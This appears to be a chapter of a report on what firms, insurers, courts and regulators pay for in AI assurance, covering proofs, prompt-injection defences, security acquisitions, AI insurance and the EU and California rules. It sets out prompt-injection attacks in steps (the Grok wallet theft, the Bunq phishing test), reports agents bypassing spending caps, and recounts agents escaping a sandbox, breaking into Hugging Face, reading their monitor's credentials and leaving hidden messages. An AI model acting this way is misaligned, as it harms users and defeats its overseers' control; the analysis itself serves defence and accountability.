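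On a wet road the rear car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, not the assumed 5. It then needs 50 metres to stop and the safe gap grows to 45 metres, so a car that keeps to 35 can hit the one in front even though the proof contains no error. Dickson sees this as the whole problem. Supporters of the approach see an explicit assumption as an improvement, because a sensor can detect rain and an auditor can dispute the figure of 5. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for models that are uncertain or deliberately pessimistic.

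The results of autumn 2026 settle one part of this dispute. The 180 million lines of proof produced in a few weeks show that the necessary proofs can be written for software, which a sceptic could reasonably doubt in 2024. The results do not answer Dickson's main objection, because the 239 theorems needed a model of a simple processor and a part of Linux, both of which people designed and documented. The approach looks plausible for grids and cars, where engineers have trusted such models for decades. It lacks both the world model and the specification for a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers.

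### Which proofs have buyers

Companies have begun to buy proofs that AI writes about ordinary software. Curve stands to lose depositors if its pools fail, it can write down what a pool must never do, and the proofs are now cheap enough. The same three conditions hold in parts of the business of cloud providers, banks and chip makers, so they are the most likely next customers. Maintainers of free open-source libraries have less reason to buy proofs, because they bear almost none of the loss from a flaw. A company that depends on the libraries would have to pay, as Anthropic and Google did for their own reasons, or a foundation would. The Ethereum Foundation already pays for proofs of some of the cryptographic code that its network may come to rely on.

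Proofs about the behaviour of neural networks have almost no commercial buyers, and cheaper proof writing will not change that by itself. A company that runs a chatbot loses money when the chatbot invents a refund policy or leaks a customer's data. A robustness proof would barely change the chance of those failures, so in the buyer's rule p1 would nearly equal p0, and even a free proof would save almost nothing. Public money pays for most of the work on world models, as it did for theorem provers in the 1970s.

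Aviation could become an exception, because a manufacturer there can benefit from a proof even if it doesn't expect the proof to prevent accidents. It would pay for a proof about a small learned component with a few physical inputs if a regulator accepted the proof in place of flight tests or extra data. Doubt about what regulators would accept held back the use of DO-333, and regulators are still drafting the rules for learned components.

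## What theft and wrong answers pay for in AI

Companies buy almost no proofs about neural networks, but they pay to protect the AI systems they use. The security company Palo Alto Networks told investors in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Prisma AIRS, its product for securing AI, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of its general release. A firm that deploys AI can lose money directly if a thief tricks the system into handing over money or data, or if the system gives wrong answers that the firm must compensate people for.

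### How a message becomes a payment

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a command line. The software around the model gives it the user's request, and the model writes a call to a tool. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model, which writes the next call.

When a language model reads a stranger's email for a user, the email and the user's request end up in the same text. The model has learned to follow instructions in text, and it has no reliable way to tell whose instructions it is reading. The Morris worm of 1988 also worked by getting computers to treat incoming data as instructions. Chip and software makers have since found ways to keep data and instructions apart in a computer's memory, but a language model receives both as text in a single input.

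On 4 May 2026 a thief used this weakness against Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, which answers questions on the social network X. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing posts, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and so Grok's account had one. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from public posts:

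1. The attacker found a membership token in Grok's wallet, which reportedly gave the wallet wider rights to transfer money.
2. The attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code and tagged Grok.
3. Grok translated the message into plain English in a public reply, which included the tag of Bankr's bot.
4. The bot took the reply for an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens, worth about $155,000 to $200,000.

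The attacker never had the wallet's key, and translating a message is ordinary work for a chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) notes that the theft did not depend on a flaw in a smart contract, so a proof about the token's contract would not have stopped it. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers left out this safeguard when they rewrote the agent, much as Vyper's developers had dropped a check on their lock. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had been returned.

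Other attacks are demonstrations. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the transfer description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed the customer a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection against such attacks. In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant Copilot leak a company's data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers it had harmed.

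Criminals have begun to try the same thing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. An attacker can also cause a loss without stealing anything. *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (Tech Times, 2026) describes research in which a malicious tool led an agent to make long chains of calls. The agent still finished its task, but the query cost up to 658 times as much, so a 5-cent query would cost about $33.

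The Grok theft was small. Thieves took well over a thousand times as much from Kelp's bridge two weeks earlier.

### Filters that look for attacks

The most common defence is a classifier, a small model trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text. An input classifier checks text before the agent reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. An output classifier does the same for what the agent writes. These checks are fast. Fiddler AI, which sells both kinds, says its models add less than 80 milliseconds to a request.

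Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences on simulated tasks in banking, travel and office chat. Their *AutoDojo* (2026) compares a fixed attack, which is the same text every time, with an attack that adapts. For the second, a language model rewrites the text up to six times, and all it learns is whether each version worked. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the agent, these shares of the attacks succeeded:

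| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapting attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, which removes suspect text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which limits the agent to a plan and has a model judge suspect instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the adapting attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard therefore stopped a little under half of the thefts, though it appeared to stop all of them in the fixed test.

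PIGuard and ProtectAI also blocked harmless text that the agents needed, so the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model. That loss belongs in C, the cost term of the buyer's rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does $1 million worth of work a year, and that there is a 20% chance each year that somebody tricks it into sending away $500,000. A classifier that halves the chance saves $50,000 a year on average. If it also blocks a quarter of the work, it costs $250,000 a year before the licence fee. A vendor therefore has good reason to set its classifier to block less, which lets more attacks through.

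Newer models need less protection from added defences. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. But attackers can easily try many times. On the same model, the adapting attack got past DRIFT in 1.5% of cases. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.985^100, or 78%.

Attacks also succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task unspecified. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the whole action, while "do the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the agent to take its instructions from the list. An attacker who can write to the list can add a malicious task that looks like an ordinary one. With PIGuard in place, the adapting attack succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open ones. This is a problem because people buy agents so that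 they can leave details open.

### Limits on what an agent may do

A firm can limit the damage from an attack without having to recognise it. Ordinary software between the agent and the payment service can cap daily spending, allow payments only to approved recipients, or hold a large payment until a person confirms it. Bankr already offered some of these controls, and CryptoSlate lists all three as the ones that would have changed the outcome.

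In the buyer's rule, a classifier lowers the chance of a theft, while a cap on payouts lowers L, the size of the loss. If the agent in the example can pay out only $5,000 a day and the firm notices a theft within a day, the expected loss falls from $100,000 a year to $1,000. A classifier that halves the remaining risk then saves $500 a year, which would barely cover the licence. At CrowdStrike, a cheap check on the length of a list weakened the case for a proof in the same way.

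A cap is also the easiest defence to prove correct. "No more than $5,000 leaves in a day" is an invariant like the bank's, and it holds whatever the attacker writes, because the software enforcing it never reads the attacker's text. The cap does not ensure that money sent within the limit goes to the right recipient.

The agent must not be able to lift the cap, though. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale gave ten leading models access to an inbox that received the one-time passwords for changing a user's spending policy. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of the ten bypassed the policy and raised the cap. Drift's thieves had similarly removed its withdrawal limits by gaining the powers that controlled them.

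Progent, another defence that Ma and colleagues tested, lets the agent make only the tool calls that the user's request seems to need, and updates these permissions as the work goes on. The adapting attack succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Google DeepMind published a more ambitious design, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models and a small interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a request to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

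1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, asks the second model for Bob's address and sends the message.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the second step, the second model reads the channel and returns an address. This model has no tools.
3. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, which records where the value came from and who may read it.
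4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

An attacker gains nothing by writing "forward all files to me" in the channel, because the model that makes the plan never reads the channel. But the attacker could write a false address for Bob, and the second model might return it. The tags guard against this by marking the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a rule that allows messages only to trusted recipients blocks the call.

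Of the common defences against prompt injection, this comes closest to a proof. The rule depends on a value's origin, not its wording, so the result covers every text an attacker could write. Ma and colleagues accept this reasoning on the condition that somebody writes the rules correctly. The user must also be able to trust the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. Rules about tool calls also don't stop the second model from returning a false summary, which the user may believe.

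CaMeL makes an agent less useful. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, against 84% for an undefended agent. Others have measured a larger gap. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of their five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. When Nikolaou and colleagues tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. It failed some because the model planned badly, but it refused at least 17 because the plan broke a security rule. "Pay the bill in this file" is such a task. The payee and the amount both come from a file that a stranger may have written, so a strict rule refuses to do what the user asked. A person can approve the payment, but then the agent saves less work.

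*CaMeLoT* adds a model checker, which examines the plan before any of it runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lets the agent disconnect the computer before getting approval, the checker returns the steps that lead to the violation, and the planning model uses them to repair the plan. In one test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a rule about the order of steps, something that must eventually happen, or untrusted data. The checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only those that broke rules about untrusted data. The researchers had chosen the rules to show what CaMeL cannot express, so this result is only weak evidence of how often such plans occur.

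The method reproduced only 22 of the 28 security rules from the CaMeL benchmark, because the other six depend on facts that nobody knows until the plan runs. It also treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so, like abstract interpretation, it can reject a safe plan. The researchers work at two universities and Norway's defence research establishment, so here too public institutions are doing the early work on the technique closest to proof.

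If a cap has already reduced the possible loss to a few thousand dollars, a design that refuses a sixth of the harmless work does not pay for itself. With confidential data, a daily cap doesn't help if one leaked file does all the damage, so L stays large. The buyer's rule therefore implies that, up to the end of 2028, firms will protect agents that make payments mainly with caps and approvals, while designs that track where data came from will sell first for agents that read confidential files. This prediction fails if payment companies become the main buyers of such designs, or if firms still guard their confidential files with classifiers alone at the end of 2028. It could also fail if models become so resistant to injected instructions that nobody needs the extra design.

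### Security firms buy the start-ups

Large security companies have bought many of the start-ups that make classifiers and testing tools, but the buyers have disclosed only some of the prices. Check Point reports that it paid about $190 million in net cash for Lakera in late 2025. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* had estimated $300 million, so other press figures deserve some caution. The figure for Protect AI comes from *PANW's AI Threat Defense Expands*, on the investor site Zacks. Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) takes its figure for the latest deal from the Wall Street Journal and adds that Fiddler probably accounts for about four fifths of the sum.

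| Buyer and year | Start-up | What it sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Automated attacks on models, filters for inputs and outputs | Not disclosed |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | Protect AI | Scans of models for tampering, detection of prompt injection | $700 million (press) |
| Check Point, 2025 | Lakera | Filters for chatbots and agents | $190 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2026 | Fiddler AI | Testing before launch, monitoring in use | About $400 million (press) |
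| CrowdStrike, 2026 | Dreadnode | Simulated attacks with more than 100 methods | About $100 million (press) |

CrowdStrike also announced a switch that lets administrators shut down a misbehaving agent, cut it off from the network and prevent it from restarting. Investors are still funding newcomers. HiddenLayer raised $100 million to protect agents while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026), published the same day, describes a company that checks the plug-ins an agent uses for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

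Some deals that mention AI in their announcements don't belong in the table. For example, Proofpoint agreed to pay $6.3 billion for Varonis partly to strengthen its AI security (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*), but Varonis has long sold tools for protecting company data in general.

These sums are far larger than any publicly documented theft through prompt injection, so the money came before any comparable known loss. That makes Airbus, with its certificates, a closer parallel than Intel or Curve. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that uncertainty about the risks is a major barrier to companies adopting AI. If a security department will not let a firm use agents without some protection, the protection is worth whatever the agents are worth to the firm. This value is g in the buyer's rule, the gain that comes even if no attack would have happened,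 and it can be large when the expected theft is small. It also gives the firm a reason to care more about having a product than about how well the product works.

### Testing and monitoring for wrong answers

Most wrong answers cost little, but a busy chatbot can give many of them, and some are expensive. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report.

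Teams usually start by buying a testing tool. They collect questions with known answers, run them after every change to the system and count the errors. Suppose a chatbot answers 300 such questions correctly. If its error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the team can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. At 10,000 answers a day, the chatbot could still give almost 100 wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that customers ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

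Monitoring covers the questions customers actually ask. The software records each answer and the steps that led to it, and a second model grades the answers, for example on whether they agree with the company's documents. The second model can also make mistakes, but it can check far more answers than people could. Deutscher describes how Fiddler's customers use the records to find the step that went wrong. Before launch, the same software tries different combinations of models and settings and picks the one with the lowest risk.

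All the terms of the buyer's rule favour these tools. The firm that runs the chatbot pays for many of the mistakes, in refunds and extra calls to its staff. The mistakes are frequent enough for the firm to measure whether the tool reduces them, which aircraft makers could not do with crashes because they were too rare. The tools are also useful when nothing goes wrong, because a firm that knows its error rate can find out whether a cheaper model is good enough. But a firm buys only as much testing as its own losses justify, so it has no reason to look for bad advice that harms people who never complain.

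### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a check that uses a theorem-proving tool on a chatbot's answers. It works only where an answer follows from written rules. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days for any reason, and within two years if the product is faulty. The system goes through these steps:

1. The shop uploads its policy document, and the tool drafts variables and rules in formal logic. Here, d is the number of days since purchase, and a refund is due exactly when d ≤ 30, or when the product is faulty and d ≤ 730.
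2. Someone at the shop corrects the rules and tries them on sample questions. The tool can now write such questions itself, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).
3. A customer writes, "I bought this kettle 45 days ago. Can I return it?" The chatbot answers yes. A language model translates the exchange into logic: d = 45, and the claim is that a refund is due.
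4. A solver looks for a case that fits the facts and the rules but makes the claim false. It finds one, in which the kettle is not faulty. It also looks for a case that makes the claim true, and finds one in which the kettle is faulty.

The claim is therefore neither proved nor refuted, because it depends on whether the kettle is faulty, which nobody has mentioned. The chatbot can revise its answer to "yes, if it is faulty", which follows from the rules in every case. If the customer had said that the kettle worked perfectly, the original answer would be false in every case, and the tool would report a contradiction.

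The fourth step is a proof, but the third relies on a model's judgment, and AWS has changed its description of the product accordingly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) instead claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". If a customer writes that the kettle arrived with a scratch, a model has to decide whether that counts as faulty, and the solver treats that decision as fact. The rules can also be wrong, for example if the shop counts the 30 days from delivery but the formula counts them from purchase.

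A buyer also needs to know what the 99% refers to. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If the check approves 99% of the right answers, it approves 891 of them, but it could also approve any number of the wrong ones. If instead 99% of the approved answers are right, only about 9 wrong ones get through. AWS's wording fits the first meaning better, but buyers probably care more about the second.

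AWS's automated reasoning checks need precise rules and cannot handle ambiguous situations or decisions that call for human judgement, according to HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), which reproduces AWS's own account. AWS says the tool accepts documents of up to about 100 pages. Within those limits, the economics are good. The specification already exists as a policy document, just as a specification already existed for Intel's arithmetic. Amazon had also employed automated reasoning specialists for its own cloud for years, and it could spread the tool's cost over many customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) names finance, healthcare and legal services as the main markets, where a record of which rule an answer followed is valuable in itself. VentureBeat's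 *For regulated industries, AWS's neurosymbolic AI promises safe, explainable agent automation* presents the checks as a way to give such firms the confidence to use AI at all.

By the same reasoning, firms should buy these checks for questions such as who qualifies for a loan, a refund or parental leave, but not for open-ended advice, where nobody can write the rules down. If banks or hospitals routinely pay for logical checks on open-ended advice by the end of 2028, either the reasoning is wrong or somebody has found a way to write specifications that was not available in 2026.

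### Can buyers tell good protection from bad?

All of this assumes that a buyer knows roughly how much a tool reduces the risk. Anderson's used-car problem applies here too, and AI makes it worse. Tomei and colleagues describe large companies as uncertain how to measure the risks of AI, let alone reduce them, so they may simply pay for the label "AI security".

An advertised accuracy figure alone does not tell buyers whether an agent will still be usable with the filter in place. YesPress' *Silmaril* (2026), a promotional profile, credits a start-up's filter with 95.6% accuracy across 131 attack techniques. Suppose the filter is also right 95.6% of the time on harmless text, and one document in 10,000 contains an attack. Out of 10,000 documents, the filter will probably catch the attack, but it will also block about 440 harmless ones.

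A vendor could also report excellent test results for a product that does nothing. The fixed attack failed 99.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any filter tested on that model with that attack would seem to work. PIGuard's perfect score on the fixed attack was nearly as uninformative, though its developers did nothing dishonest.

The objection is strongest for classifiers, because they are the hardest products for a buyer to check. A buyer can test a spending cap in a minute by asking the agent to pay one dollar more than the cap allows. Monitoring tools are harder to check, but a firm can compare the errors they report with its customers' complaints. The worst products will therefore probably survive longest among classifiers, which are also the products that security firms have been most eager to acquire.

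Independent tests could correct some of this. Ma and colleagues have published their benchmark, so a buyer can run it against a vendor's product, or insist that the vendor do so, for little more than the price of computing time. Tomei and colleagues favour audits by outsiders, whose published findings would give buyers information that sellers now keep to themselves. But a buyer who wants the product mainly to satisfy its own security department has little reason to ask for a harder test. Other buyers would learn how far to trust a well-known filter only after a costly theft from a firm that had bought one.

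## What courts, insurers and regulators pay for in AI

Firms protect the AI systems they run because thefts and wrong answers cost them money directly. When an AI system harms somebody else, its maker often loses money only if a court, an insurer or a regulator imposes a cost. A court can order the maker to pay after the harm, an insurer can charge for the risk beforehand or refuse to cover it, and a regulator can keep a product off the market until the maker provides evidence about it.

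### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get a true reading, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated network. Its only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software from public libraries. The agents got out in these steps:

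1. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.
2. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models and data, might hold the answers to their test.
3. They broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and another unknown flaw.
4. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

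Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was supposed to monitor the agents.

OpenAI had received two warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages on an improvised board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work.

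### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and deceptive business practices and under its law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI lacked several safeguards:

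- It removed the models' protections during testing but ran them in a sandbox with exploitable flaws.
- It ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks and, by its own account, learned of the attack from the victim.
- It did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, specifies the continuous monitoring promised in the company's Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks.

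Bonta also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on any of these claims. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

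The suit is partly about who should bear the losses. Bonta writes that governments, businesses and the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A legal group called LASST had made the same point in its own suit in September, accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. Lotz (2026) notes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a recent California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

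The amount OpenAI could lose is very uncertain. Headwaters Wire puts the civil penalty at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading promise, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to and to remove the nuisance, which can be expensive. In another California nuisance case, three makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards cleaning up old houses.

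### Records that help and records that hurt

A company in OpenAI's position would want to show the court what it knew and did before the attack. The allegations suggest which evidence would be useful:

- a dated report from outsiders who tried to break out of the sandbox before the models were let loose in it
- logs which show that monitoring was running, who saw each alert and why they let the test go on
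- a check, made at the time, that the test met the company's own safety framework
- a full list of earlier escapes and what the company changed after each one.

These are audits, monitoring and red-teaming, applied to the test environment as much as to the model. Proof could also help. A tool that searches for a path from the sandbox to the internet would have immediately found one through the software service if the engineers had configured it to assume that attackers could take over the service. Whether a prover found the fault in the DAO depended on the same assumption about strangers' code.

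But a record can also help the plaintiff. The alert of 27 June shows both that monitoring worked and that OpenAI had notice. A company that tests less has fewer such records, so a lawyer may see a reason not to test. Ignorance may not be a defence, though, because LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the unauthorised access or were wilfully blind to it. California also generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault. OpenAI can therefore make the changes that CyberScoop lists, such as tighter network access during tests and alerts to staff within 30 minutes, without conceding the case.

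Companies also cannot easily discard the records they have. In August MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in, and Alabama followed with a subpoena. Bonta complains that his subpoenas produced mainly blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the court agrees the response was inadequate, other developers will have a reason to keep incident records in a form they can hand over.

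### How an insurer prices a failure

Few companies want to wait for a slow lawsuit to learn what a failure costs, and an insurer gives them a price in advance. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance a year that a chatbot causes a loss of $1 million. The insurer expects 10 claims a year, totaling $10 million, or $10,000 a firm. If the failures are independent, it would receive more than 20 claims in a year only about once in 600 years. An insurer that charges each firm $15,000 a year and keeps a modest reserve can almost always pay.

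Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same language model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update breaks every chatbot at once. The average cost is still $10,000 a firm, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it. Tomei and colleagues identify such shared components as one reason AI is hard to insure. In 2025, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

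The 1% is also hard to estimate. Car insurers have decades of claims from drivers who change slowly, but an AI provider may replace a model within months, and claims against the old model are little help in predicting claims against the new one. Tomei and colleagues add that insurers cannot see inside the models and that courts have not settled who is liable when one fails.

Insurance on its own weakens a firm's incentive to pay for assurance. A firm with a $1 million loss and a $50,000 deductible bears only 5% of that loss. The insurer can restore the incentive through the premium. If a test shows that a firm's chance of a loss is 0.5% instead of 1%, the expected claim falls by $4,750, and the insurer can offer a discount of up to that amount. The firm will then pay for the test if it costs less than the discount. This works only if test results predict claims, which nobody has yet shown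 for AI. Tomei and colleagues cite encouraging examples from other fields. Insurers charge firms less if they have good computer security and turn away firms with too little of it, and owners of commercial buildings have put on new roofs to get better rates.

### Exclusions

Many insurers have avoided the risk. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute exclusion, which excludes claims based on any use of AI from policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. ISO, which writes standard wording for American insurers, followed with exclusions for general liability policies, which many businesses buy to cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, dates these forms to January 2026. The broadest excludes all three kinds of harm if they arise out of generative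 AI, and a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar harms.

In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August and found no admitted product, meaning one sold under state regulators' supervision, to replace the lost cover. By September, in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, Rosanes (2026) described the clause as a gap that brokers might not have noticed.

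It is unclear how far the words "arising out of" reach. If a contractor uses a chatbot to draft a maintenance schedule, the schedule omits a bolt, and a railing falls on somebody, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, even though it has an ordinary cause, a loose railing. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new clauses. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Policies that do not mention AI could also lead to disputed claims in several kinds of insurance, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

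An exclusion returns the whole loss to the firm that uses the AI system. In the example above, the firm's share of the loss goes from 5% back to 100%, so testing becomes worth twenty times as much to it. But a firm will not respond to an exclusion it does not know about, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, tells brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered.

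### Policies for AI and the tests behind them

A small market now sells the cover that general policies leave out. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has guaranteed the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that sells through the Lloyd's of London market, offered a policy that can pay when a system gets worse. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when the policy began and later fell to 85%, the policyholder could claim for the resulting losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also started in 2025. It insures AI agents for up to $50 million and ties the cover to its own standard, AIUC-1.

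What an assessor examines differs a good deal:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What it says little about |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's guarantee | How often the system errs on representative data, and how stable that rate is | Harm that does not show up in the agreed error rate |
| Armilla's assessment | Accuracy, and behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs, before cover begins | Uses that the firm adds later |
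| AIUC-1 | The company's controls, plus simulated attacks on the agent that look for leaked data, invented facts, harmful answers and unsafe actions, repeated at least every three months | Models that the developer has not released |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that insurers can take into account | Whether the company has procedures for managing AI | Whether any particular system behaves well |

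AIUC-1 is the closest thing to a technical test with financial consequences. An accredited outside auditor reviews the controls, and a certificate lasts a year. In early 2026 the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents based on this certification.

This arrangement has one advantage over the Common Criteria laboratories, whose customers are the vendors. An insurer pays claims if its standard misses a serious weakness, so it shares the interests of those who rely on the product. The advantage lasts only while the insurer earns more from avoiding claims than from selling certificates. There have been too few claims involving AI agents to show whether certified agents fail less often.

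These policies pay for much the same evidence that firms already buy to protect their own systems. The amounts are small compared with the largest claims against AI developers. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had copied.

### What the European Union requires

Legislators can demand evidence even if nobody has sued or bought insurance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does this in two ways, and only one was in operation at the end of 2026.

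The first applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides who gets a loan or controls a safety function in a machine. The provider must manage the risks, document the design, keep logs, test for accuracy and carry out a conformity assessment before selling the system. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies check some systems that identify people by their faces or other features, and many that are part of products such as medical devices.

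These duties were due to start in August 2026. The technical standards for meeting them were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. The European Parliament and the member states then backed a delay to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A company that had hired staff to prepare the evidence for 2026 had spent money on evidence it could not yet use to enter the market.

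The second set of duties covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, outside evaluators should normally test the most capable models too.

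None of this clearly covered the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model it never offered to anyone.

### California and New York

California's law on frontier models, the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. It must also summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models that it uses only internally. Outside checks are optional. An earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

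Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. According to KQED, the definition covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the type of evaluation OpenAI was running in July. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

The law's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In February 2026, Tyler Johnston's group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without following its own framework. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that under the law a company basically has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law therefore creates some demand for evidence that a company followed its plan, but little for evidence that the plan was adequate.

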